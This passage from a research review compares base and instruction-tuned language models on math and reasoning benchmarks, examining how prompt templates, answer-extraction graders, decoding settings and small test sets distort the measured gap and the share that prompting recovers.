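| Gemma 2 9B | 70.2 → 88.1 | 36.4 → 49.4 | 69.4 → 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.6 → 91.1 | 42.1 → 55.6 | 74.8 → 74.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.4 → 89.2 | 24.2 → 75.6 | 50.9 → 72.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.0 → 94.4 | 43.3 → 83.8 | 72.6 → 85.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 → 95.9 | 50.0 → 89.0 | 77.7 → 87.6 |

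In the Gemma 3 family, the GSM8K gap between base and tuned models narrows with size, from 51 points to 13, partly because the larger tuned models solve almost all the problems. On MATH it narrows much less, from 51 points to 39. An 11-point gain, which the structured prompt gave Qwen-72B, would close less than a third of that 39-point gap.

The two generations also show how much the gap depends on the tuning recipe. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, the base model's MATH score rose by 8 points and the tuned model's by 33. Google changed its post-training between the two releases. The newer models learned from a larger tuned model's outputs and then from reinforcement learning, which included rewards for correct answers to math problems. A prompt that brought the base model level with its tuned version in 2024 could have fallen far short a year later, even if it helped the base model just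 as much.

Tuned models' scores have since risen again. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the tuned 31-billion-parameter model solves 89.2 per cent of AIME 2026 in thinking mode, compared with 20.8 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The table that lists these results has no base-model scores.

The measured gap between a base model and its tuned version can differ considerably between laboratories. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization*, mainly studied model compression but also tested several released pairs on GSM8K. They gave both models in each pair five examples and used the same testing software and answer extraction. Gemma 3 4B scored 38 per cent as a base model and 76 per cent after tuning, a gap of 38 points compared with Google's 51. The base scores agree almost exactly, so nearly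 all of the difference comes from the tuned scores. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), another Google paper, lists 84.0 per cent for a post-trained Gemma 3 4B that may not be the public release.

The instruction-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 25 per cent in tests by He and colleagues, while Google reports 62.8 per cent. Giving base and tuned models identical prompts may therefore be unfair, because a format that suits a base model may lower the score of one trained on chat.

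The other pairs in that study gained less. InternLM2-1.8B went from 23 to 34 per cent and Minitron-4B from 25 to 31. He and colleagues think Gemma's large rise probably comes from mathematics and code in the tuning data. They also tested a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and its GSM8K score fell from 21 to 18 per cent. That fits their explanation, although the model was already damaged by compression and may not be typical.

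Qwen's scores are harder to pair because Alibaba tests the base and tuned models on different benchmarks. The Qwen3-4B base model scores 54.1 per cent on the full MATH test with four examples, while the tuned model's results are for MATH-500. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a MATH-500 score of 70.8 per cent for the base model. The tuned version scores 84.8 answering directly and 97.0 in thinking mode, so tuning appears to add between 14 and 26 points. MATH-500 is meant to be representative of MATH, so most of the almost 17-point difference between the two base scores probably comes from the test procedure.

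On GSM8K the same base model already scores 87.8 per cent with four examples, which leaves little for tuning or a better prompt to add. The high score may be partly due to the synthetic textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and instructions in Alibaba's pretraining data. Llama 3 8B, an older base model of twice the size, scores 55.3 per cent in Alibaba's tests. Tuning can still help a model trained heavily on mathematics when the test is harder. The 7-billion-parameter base model in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* scores 91.6 per cent on GSM8K but 55.4 per cent on MATH, where its tuned version scores 83.6 per cent. This comparison favours tuning, because the tuning data included problems from the training sets of both tests.

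For Olmo 3 7B, Ettinger and colleagues report a base score of 40.0 per cent on MATH, compared with 87.3 for the finished Instruct model and 95.1 for Think. Among the other developers' base models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.4 per cent on GSM8K and 19.2 on MATH, close to Alibaba's figures for Llama 3 8B. But their MATH score for the Qwen3-8B base model, 51.6 per cent, was 9 points below Alibaba's. A 9-point difference could by itself make a prompt seem to close a fifth of a 45-point gap between base and tuned scores.

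### Few pairs on logical reasoning

BigBenchHard is the only logical-reasoning test with a useful number of paired scores. Tuning made almost no difference to Gemma 2 on this test, as the table shows, but added 10 to 21 points to the Gemma 3 models. The Gemma 3 gains are smaller than the same models' gains on MATH, perhaps because Google's training rewards partly targeted mathematics. They also seem fairly robust, since Alibaba's scores for the base models are within about 2 points of Google's, and *T5Gemma 2* reports 71.7 per cent for a post-trained 4-billion-parameter version, close to Google's 72.2.

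The choice of base model can matter as much as tuning. With three examples, the untuned Qwen3-32B scores 87.4 per cent on BigBenchHard, almost the same as the tuned Gemma 3 27B, which scores 87.6. Both figures are averages over tasks that range from formal logic to language and general knowledge, so they are weak evidence about deduction in particular.

FOLIO and ProofWriter test deduction more directly. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes FOLIO as 1,430 expert-written inference problems with translations into formal logic, and ProofWriter as a test in which the model must judge from a small set of facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Paired base and tuned scores on these tests are scarce because researchers usually start from a model that is already tuned. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning raises the FOLIO score of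 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.7 to 62.8 per cent and its ProofWriter score from 48.7 to 67.3. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) tests a prompt-only method, which would suit a base model well, on models that include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.

The term "base model" can also mislead. *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) lists FOLIO and ProofWriter results under the heading "Base Model" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two tuned versions of Gemma 2. It uses "base" to mean the models that further training started from, though all three had already been tuned.

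Paired scores seem to be even rarer for knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. BigBenchHard includes a similar task, but developers normally publish only the average for the whole collection. Most of the evidence on whether prompting can close the gap is therefore about mathematics.

### What a fair comparison requires

None of these comparisons treats the two models equally in every respect that matters. A fair comparison would at least try the same number of prompts on each model, choose the best for each using practice problems, and only then run the test. If researchers try 50 prompts on the base model and one on the tuned model, the best of the 50 will look good partly by chance.

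They should also make that choice separately for each test. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that adding a marker that opens a reasoning trace raised a small base model's score from 60.7 to 73.4 per cent on MATH-500, but lowered it from 80.5 to 46.1 per cent on GSM8K. The solved examples in both prompts were in the style of MATH problems, which may be why the GSM8K score fell.

The base and tuned models also need the same number of attempts and a similar opportunity to vary them. Researchers could branch on the first token for both models, or sample both at several temperatures and report the full range of scores. They should report pass@1 alongside pass@20.

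Token budgets are harder to equalise. The Qwen3-4B base model wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer on MATH-500, whereas Alibaba allowed its tuned models up to 32,768. Twenty base-model answers of that length would use about 24,000 tokens, less than the limit for one tuned answer. Matching total tokens would therefore allow the base model many attempts, but the evaluator would still need a way to pick the right one. A low limit per answer favours the base model, because it cuts off a thinking model before it reaches a conclusion. Reporting accuracy at several limits, with the tokens each model used, would let readers see how the limit affects each model.

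Researchers need to try any new prompt on the tuned model as well as the base model. In Munjal and colleagues' GSM8K tests of Llama3-70B, adding eight solved examples to the prompt raised the base model's score by 4.6 points and the tuned model's by 33.4. The base model led by 3.9 points when both models received the examples, but it would have appeared to lead by 37 if only the base model had received them.

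## How templates, answer extraction and small test sets change the gap

The gap between a base model and its tuned version is measured from the plain base score, which can change by tens of points depending on how a laboratory runs the test. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model on MATH-500 with several templates, keeping the weights, problems and decoding settings the same. The model solved 0.0 per cent of the problems with one template, 50.6 per cent with another and 69.0 per cent when it received the question alone.

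### Four ways to ask the same question

The template that produced the zero comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model with reinforcement learning. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part in its own tags, and it ends with the tag that opens the reasoning. The Qwen template uses the role markers of Alibaba's chat models and a system message that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tried four solved examples, the traditional prompt for a base model. The table gives MATH-500 scores, in per cent, for two model sizes.

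| Input | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

Both models did best with no help at all, possibly because their pretraining data included questions followed directly by answers.

Even the best of these scores is below the tuned model's. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that the released instruct version of the 7-billion-parameter model scores 82.9 per cent, close to the 83.6 that Alibaba reports on the full MATH test. The base model is therefore 14 points behind with the question alone, 32 with the Qwen template and 83 with the R1 template.

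Chat templates can lower the scores of larger base models too. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B base model on MATH-500. It scored 70.1 per cent with the question alone, but only 46.8 and 41.7 per cent with two chat templates that asked for a boxed answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the same three inputs gave 34.9, 34.9 and 32.3 per cent, so a template that sharply lowers a model's score on one test can barely change its score on another.

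Leaving out the template does not suit every base model, though. Liu, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each model's output answered the question or merely continued the text, using 500 problems from the MATH training set. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models always answered, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all the models tested. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, which had reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to zero. Testing all base models with one format will therefore underestimate some of them.

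### How a template can lower a score

A model that solves 345 of 500 problems when it sees only the question can still solve the easiest ones when tags surround the question, so the zero must come mostly from the form of its output. Perhaps the model never got past the reasoning section within the 3,000 tokens it was allowed, or wrote its answer where the grading program did not check.

*OPDArena* (2026) has better evidence on the mechanism because it includes output lengths. It compares Qwen base models on MATH-500 with and without Alibaba's chat template, which the base releases have not learned, according to Qwen's documentation. Scores are percentages averaged over eight answers per problem, and lengths are in tokens.

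| Base model | Score, question alone | Score, chat template | Length, question alone | Length, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.1 | 4.6 | 1,074 | 13,229 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.6 | 25.8 | 1,073 | 5,885 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7 | 37.1 | 719 | 6,386 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 57.0 | 787 | 697 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 67.5 | 712 | 1,068 |

The limit was 16,384 tokens, so a mean of 13,229 implies that most of the smallest model's answers ran until the limit cut them off. A base model that doesn't stop can be marked wrong even after solving the problem, because it may invent and answer a second question, and a program that reads the last answer will then grade the wrong one. Excess length can't be the whole explanation, however, because Qwen2.5-7B lost 10 points with the template while writing slightly less.

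Estimates of the gap for the smallest model also differ widely between two laboratories. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model at 3.3 per cent on MATH-500 and its instruct version at 57.5. They say they used appropriate chat templates, and their base score is close to the 4.6 that *OPDArena* reports with the chat template, so the template probably explains the low score. With the question alone, the same base model scores 47.1. Tuning therefore appears to close a gap of 54 points in Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, but only about 10 when the base model is given the question alone.

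### Reinforcement-learning gains measured from a low start

A low base score matters most when researchers compare against it to show that a new training method works. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in Alibaba's releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised tests. In most of the papers, the starting model scored well below those figures, and in quite a few the trained model did too.

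Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, which drew attention because its training raised scores even when the rewards had little to do with correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, 24.6 with rewards that favoured incorrect answers and 28.8 with rewards that favoured correct ones. But *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49 per cent, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 for the same model. Measured from 64.3, the random-reward model's final score of about 70 would be a gain of only 6 points, and the correct-reward model's 78 would be a gain of 14. The base model already scores 69.0 when given the question alone, so changing the prompt raises its score by roughly as much as training on random rewards.

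Chandak and colleagues suspect ordinary causes: unsuitable prompt formats, answers that the grading program failed to read, poor sampling temperatures, short output limits and no solved examples. They concede that comparing a trained model without examples to a base model with them is not fully fair. But they argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

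In the online discussion of the review, one reader pointed out that the reviewers had not rerun the trained models, so a better test setup might add the same 15 points to the trained score as to the base score and leave the gain unchanged. The reader also thought 49 per cent was believable, since Alibaba reported only 55.4 for this model with four examples. The reviewers replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH test and that two other papers had found 63.6 and 64.8 on MATH-500. They agreed that rerunning everything in one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released. Their main point was that if different generation settings can raise accuracy, a higher score after training need not mean better reasoning.

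The objection is a good one, and the review alone isn't enough to answer it. The review gives reason to doubt the size of the reported gains, but it doesn't show that the true gains are zero.

Tests of other models, whose weights are public, suggest that some of the gain is usually real. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three RL-trained counterparts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same setup as the base model. The three models scored between 76.5 and 79.4 per cent on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model's 64.3 and a few points below the instruct version's 82.9. All three also beat the 69.0 obtained by prompting with the question alone, though a different laboratory measured that score.

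Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with each template separately. Before training, its average over five mathematics tests was 7.9 per cent with the R1 template, 24.2 with the Qwen template and 33.1 with the question alone. With a suitable set of training problems, all three versions reached about 40. Reinforcement learning therefore appeared to add about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. Much of the 32-point gain only made up for accuracy lost by using the R1 template.

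### Where the grading program looks for the answer

A grading program has to find the answer in a model's output and then decide whether it equals the correct one. Either step can favour the base model or the instruction-tuned one.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, isolated the first step by changing only the program that extracts answers from the models' outputs. The Qwen2.5-7B base model answers one question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RL-trained counterpart puts the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a program that extracts only boxed answers gives the base model no credit.

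On 500 such questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with the box-only program. On the same outputs, it was 9.8 points with a program that also accepted clearly stated answers outside a box. It was 1.0 point with a third program, which Alibaba uses for its mathematics models and which accepts letters in running text more readily. A fourth program looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which neither model had been asked to write, and showed a loss of 1.8 points.

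Across four pairs of base and RL-trained models with 7 billion parameters, Lyu attributes 82 per cent of the reported gain on three multiple-choice tests to where the answer appeared in the response. An independent check, in which language models read the full responses, gave 77 per cent. In one pair with 32 billion parameters, the figure was only about 2 per cent, with a wide margin of error, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked. The effect also did not carry over to MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the base and RL-trained models boxed nearly every answer that could be read, so programs that read only boxed answers measured almost the same gain as Lyu's own.

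Matching a model's answer to the correct one is harder in mathematics, because the same answer can be written in many forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Munjal and colleagues graded their MATH-500 outputs twice, first with a standard rule-based grader and then with Math-Verify, a program that parses expressions before comparing them. With the standard grader, the Qwen3-14B base model scored 88.8 per cent and its tuned version 78.0, a lead of 10.8 points for the base model. With Math-Verify, they scored 85.2 and 84.4, which reduced the lead to 0.8 points.

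So one of the largest base-model leads on that test nearly disappeared, even though both models' outputs were unchanged. The tuned Llama3-70B's lead halved, from 7.2 points to 3.6, and Kimi K2 went from a 0.4-point lead for the tuned version to a 0.4-point lead for the base. Math-Verify lowered both Kimi K2 scores and both DeepSeek-V3.1 scores by about 4 to 6 points, so it is not simply the more lenient program. Munjal and colleagues checked only a limited number of cases by hand, and measuring the true gap would require a larger hand-checked sample.

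Training can also change where a model puts its answer, so a program that extracts answers may miss it. Hu and colleagues found that DAPO-32B, an RL-trained counterpart of Qwen2.5-32B, writes its result after "Answer:", as its training prompt required, while their program searched first for a boxed answer. After they changed the program for that model, DAPO-32B still scored only 68.0 per cent on MATH-500, below its base model's 70.1, perhaps because its training accepted only whole numbers as answers.

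### Solved examples as a guide to format

If a base model loses marks because the scoring program can't read its answers, a few-shot prompt may help just by showing the model how to write its final answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) think solved examples in mathematics now serve mainly this purpose.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that common test software for GSM8K takes the last number in the output as the answer. This works when the model follows the wording of a solved example's closing sentence, but fails when a model prompted without examples boxes its answer and then keeps writing. In the music problem, an output ending with "The school has 1,251 students, of whom 834 take music" would be scored as 834. Once they changed the software to read the boxed answer, the prompts without examples scored higher than all the few-shot prompts in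 that comparison.

They then altered the examples to find out which part mattered, still using the original program. Replacing the example questions with "xxx" lowered the scores somewhat. Replacing the reasoning as well lowered them further, but the examples still helped as long as they ended with "So the answer is". Without that phrase, the benefit disappeared. In a later test, replacing half the words in the examples barely lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores.

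However, every model in these experiments was already instruction-tuned. The strong ones, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, had learned to solve problems on request, so it isn't surprising that examples added little. Three weaker or older models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, did gain clearly from examples even after the correction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples supplied reasoning steps these models could not easily produce themselves. A base model could respond to examples like either the strong models or the weaker ones.

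The little direct evidence on base models is mixed. Qwen2.5-Math scored lower with four examples than with none. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model, describes large changes in base models' scores depending on the quality and length of the examples. Longer worked solutions generally raised MATH-500 scores, which suggests that examples do more than show where to put the answer, since the length of the working should make no difference to that. On harder problems, the AliceAI developers dropped the examples because the examples kept the reasoning too short.

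When comparing base and tuned models, it would help to know what share of the base model's answers the extraction program could read, with and without examples in the prompt. Lyu recommends publishing that share alongside the accuracy. If examples raise accuracy from 40 to 58 per cent and the share of readable answers from 65 to 95 per cent, accuracy among readable answers has barely changed (from 62 to 61 per cent), and most of the gain probably comes from formatting.

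### Seeds, decoding settings and hardware

Even with the prompt and grader fixed, a score varies from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this on nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, all of them already post-trained. They changed one setting at a time:

- The random seed, which determines the sequence of random choices during sampling, moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, a 40-problem competition test.
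- Temperature moved them by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but less stable ones.
- Top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, moved them by up to 8 points.
- Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points.

Shorter output limits lowered scores too.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not fully remove the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of it to rounding. The number of problems processed together, and the number and type of graphics processors, slightly change the order or precision of the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of a long solution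 then changes too.

The best settings for a base model aren't necessarily the best for a tuned one. When Hu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.6, the Qwen2.5-32B base model's score on MATH-500 rose from 70.1 to 75.2 per cent, while the score of a version fine-tuned on 920 solutions from a stronger model rose from 93.8 to 94.1. This closed about a fifth of the gap without changing the prompt. The tuned models in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests did worse without their chat template, whereas several Qwen base models do much worse with it. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model, keeping them fixed across tests and always using the chat template for instruction-tuned models.

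### How much a score can vary by chance

A test is a sample of the problems that somebody could have set. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of one run is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error of a score is 9.1 percentage points on 30 AIME problems, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 1.4 on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for a score of 50 on AIME it runs from about 32 to 68. If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 times as large, or 13 points on AIME and 3 on MATH-500. It is usually somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones.

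Averaging over many runs helps less than one might hope. Suppose a model has its own chance q of solving each problem. The quantity p(1 − p) is then the sum of two parts, the average of q(1 − q) and the variance of q between problems. With k runs, the standard error becomes

SE = √((average of q(1 − q) / k + variance of q) / n).

More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling the answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, every run gives the same score, but that score is still uncertain by 9 points as an estimate of how the model would do on next year's contest.

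In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model averaged 20.7 per cent on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. The standard error for a single run at that score is 7.4 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it only to about 6.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the test having only 30 problems.

In the same table, the instruct version averaged 15.7 per cent on AIME 2024, 5 points below the base model, which is a difference of one and a half problems. It led by 2 points on AIME 2025 and by almost 19 on MATH-500. Someone who looked only at AIME 2024 could conclude that tuning had made the model worse.

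*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns about single-run scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and adds that even two sets of five runs can give quite different results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue that Pass@k also often gives unstable rankings when there are few samples. They propose estimating each model's chance of success with an interval around it, so that readers can tell whether two models differ.

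### How a poor baseline inflates the recovery rate

All these errors affect the recovery rate. In the earlier example, a prompt that raised the base score from 40 to 58 per cent recovered 60 per cent of the gap to a tuned score of 70. Suppose a better grader raises the base score without the prompt to 55 but leaves the prompted and tuned scores unchanged, because those answers were already readable. The prompt then recovers only 3 of 15 points, or 20 per cent, which means two-thirds of the original recovery rate came from poor grading.

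The formula can also take the form

R = 1 − (tuned − prompted base) / (tuned − plain base),

which shows when the baseline matters. If the prompted model falls short of the tuned one, raising the plain base score always lowers R. If the two are equal, R is 100 per cent whatever the baseline. A claim that a prompt closes the *whole* gap is therefore fairly safe from this error, while a claim that it closes half is not. Both remain exposed to errors in the tuned score. If an unsuitable prompt or grader put the tuned model in the example at 62 instead of 70, the recovery rate would rise from 60 to 82 per cent.

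The table uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B as an example and varies only the baseline. The improved prompt is always the question alone, which scores 69.0 per cent on MATH-500, and the target is always the instruct version's score of 82.9 per cent.

| Baseline for the base model | Score | Gap to instruct version, in points | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 82.9 | 83% |
| Qwen template | 50.6 | 32.3 | 57% |
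| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 21.3 | 35% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup | 64.3 | 18.6 | 25% |

Arguably, the baseline should be the question alone, since that is the plainest input. A new prompt would then have the full 13.9-point gap left to close.

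## The same base model prompted with examples and trained on examples

Comparing a base model with its released tuned version doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the undisclosed training data. Some researchers have avoided this problem by using the same examples to prompt a base model and, separately, to train it. On general conversation, prompting and training give similar results when there are few examples. On competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 5.4 per cent with twenty long solutions in its prompt and 17.1 per cent after training on them, although the researchers tested the prompt much less thoroughly than the training.

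### Three examples in place of instruction tuning

Much of the interest in this comparison comes from URIAL, a prompt introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first measured how often tuning changes a model's choice of token. They had a tuned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 queries and checked how the base model ranked each chosen token, given the same preceding text. The chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. Most of the larger differences came early in the answer and involved words of style or caution, such as "Thank" and "However".

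Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to answer in the style of an assistant, which a prompt might also do. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three question-and-answer pairs, with each answer rewritten to open politely, go through numbered points and end with a friendly summary. They tested it on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, with responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed their tuned versions.

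These ratings measure how good an assistant's answers are, not its accuracy on problems with a known solution. High token agreement between the two models is also weak evidence about reasoning. The base model was continuing the tuned model's text at every position, and 7.8 per cent of the tuned model's tokens were still outside the base model's top three choices. At that rate, a 200-token solution would contain about 16 such tokens, and a wrong choice at one of them could make the answer wrong.

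### URIAL on a standard test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with the developers' own tuned versions on MT-Bench. This test has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4 grades the answers, with 1 as the lowest score. The tuned version had the higher average every time. The difference was small for Llama-2-70B (7.20 against 7.11) and Mistral-7B-v0.1 (6.85 against 6.67), both of which were in the original URIAL study. It was much larger for some newer models, such as Llama-3-70B (8.74 against 6.40).

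The table gives the mathematics and reasoning scores for six of the nine pairs.

| Base model | Mathematics: base with URIAL | Mathematics: tuned | Reasoning: base with URIAL | Reasoning: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 3.60 | 4.10 | 6.10 | 5.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.80 | 7.35 | 4.95 | 6.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.95 | 5.70 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5.85 | 7.03 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
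| GPT-4 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 6.90 | 9.00 |

The tuned model scores higher in mathematics in all nine pairs and in reasoning in eight. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the prompted base model's mathematics score rose by 0.2, while the tuned model's rose by 3.25. The same prompt nearly closed the gap for Llama-2-70B but left a large one for Llama-3-70B, a pattern also seen between generations of Gemma.

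These subscores are rough because each category has only about ten questions. They also include the follow-up questions, on which URIAL did worse, probably because its three examples are all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the follow-up questions rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had always picked the most likely token and applied a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on MT-Bench's opening questions, compared with 6.99 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. URIAL's examples therefore closed about 31 per cent of the gap. Adding a fourth example raised the score to 7.52 and the share of the gap closed to 65 per cent, but Zhao and colleagues had chosen that example from 100 candidates by testing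 each one on MT-Bench itself. This probably inflated the higher figure somewhat, even though they used a different grading model for the search.

### The same examples in the prompt and in training

Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning, drawing the examples for both from 4,000 instructions and answers that GPT-4-Turbo had helped to write. They put 3 to 250 examples in the prompt, as far as each model's context length allowed, and fine-tuned on 3 to 4,000.

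For Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same on MT-Bench's opening questions with up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On both models, the benefit of adding examples to the prompt levelled off after 10 to 30.

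Fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up questions. All the examples were single exchanges, and adding more of them to the prompt eventually lowered the follow-up score below what the base model got with no examples. Training on the same kind of example raised the follow-up score. The prompted model apparently copied the form of the examples too closely, whereas the trained model could apply what it had learned to a longer conversation.

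In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 the text of 25 existing answers and measured how much URIAL and fine-tuning each changed its next-token predictions. URIAL changed the predictions substantially for only the first few tokens, after which the difference from the plain base model fell to almost zero. Fine-tuning on three examples changed the predictions throughout the answer. This suggests that a few examples in the prompt mostly affect how an answer begins, and that the model then relies on the text of the answer itself. The experiment doesn't show that the lasting change from fine-tuning improved the answers.

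MT-Bench mostly tests conversation, so these results are weak evidence about performance on hard mathematics. A short example can show a model how to lay out a list or address a user, but it may not be enough to make the model check its work over thousands of tokens.

### Ninety tuned models and a correlation

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether tuned models do well on the same tasks as their base models do with examples. They tuned 90 models, all starting from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B or Mistral-7B. The main training data were 20,000 instructions made from 37 existing language datasets. They compared five settings:

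- the base model with the question alone;
- the base model with solved examples from the task's own training set;
- a model tuned on ordinary instructions;
- a model tuned to write two examples of a task before answering;
- the base model with the examples that this last tuned model had written.

For Llama-2-13B, base and tuned scores were significantly correlated across tasks, and results were similar for the other two models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't give a model fundamentally new abilities, and that pretraining data limit what both base and tuned models can do.

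They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. When no scores are tied, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's rank in one list and its rank in the other. Suppose a base model scores 10, 20 and 30 per cent on three tasks and its tuned version scores 60, 70 and 80. Every d is zero, so the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the tuned model leads by 50 points on each task.

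For Llama-2-13B, the gap between the base model prompted with examples and the tuned model varied widely by test. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the prompted base model scored 37.0 per cent, barely above the one-in-three chance level, and the tuned model scored 80.7. On GSM8K, the prompted base model scored higher, at 58.2 per cent against 51.0. Measured from the base model's scores without examples, the recovery rate is about 7 per cent on SNLI and 114 per cent on GSM8K.

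The tuned model's training data explain much of the difference, because they included SNLI but no task from the same group as GSM8K. Bigoulaeva and colleagues knew of this imbalance, and say they looked for a correlation because comparing the scores directly would be unfair.

Tasks also differ in how easy they are to guess. Random guessing would get 14 per cent on one of the logic tasks and 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question. Unless the calculation corrects for these differences, they will tend to put the tasks in a similar order for both models, whatever the models have learned.

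The study provides little evidence about mathematical or logical reasoning in particular. Of its 21 evaluation tasks, ten test language understanding and five test text generation, such as translation and summarising. GSM8K is the only mathematics test, and its scores are probably not comparable with ordinary GSM8K scores. The paper lists a chance level of 25 per cent, which would make sense for a multiple-choice version but not for the usual one. It also reports 58.2 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter base model, which is higher than the 56.8 per cent that Yu and colleagues list for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

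On Tracking Shuffled Objects with seven objects, the base model with examples scored 14.0 per cent and the tuned model 13.2. Both scores are around chance, so they are similar because neither model could do the task. The result fits Bigoulaeva and colleagues' conclusion, but their tuning used one pass over fairly simple language tasks, so it doesn't show what long training on mathematical reasoning could add.

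### Twenty long solutions to competition problems

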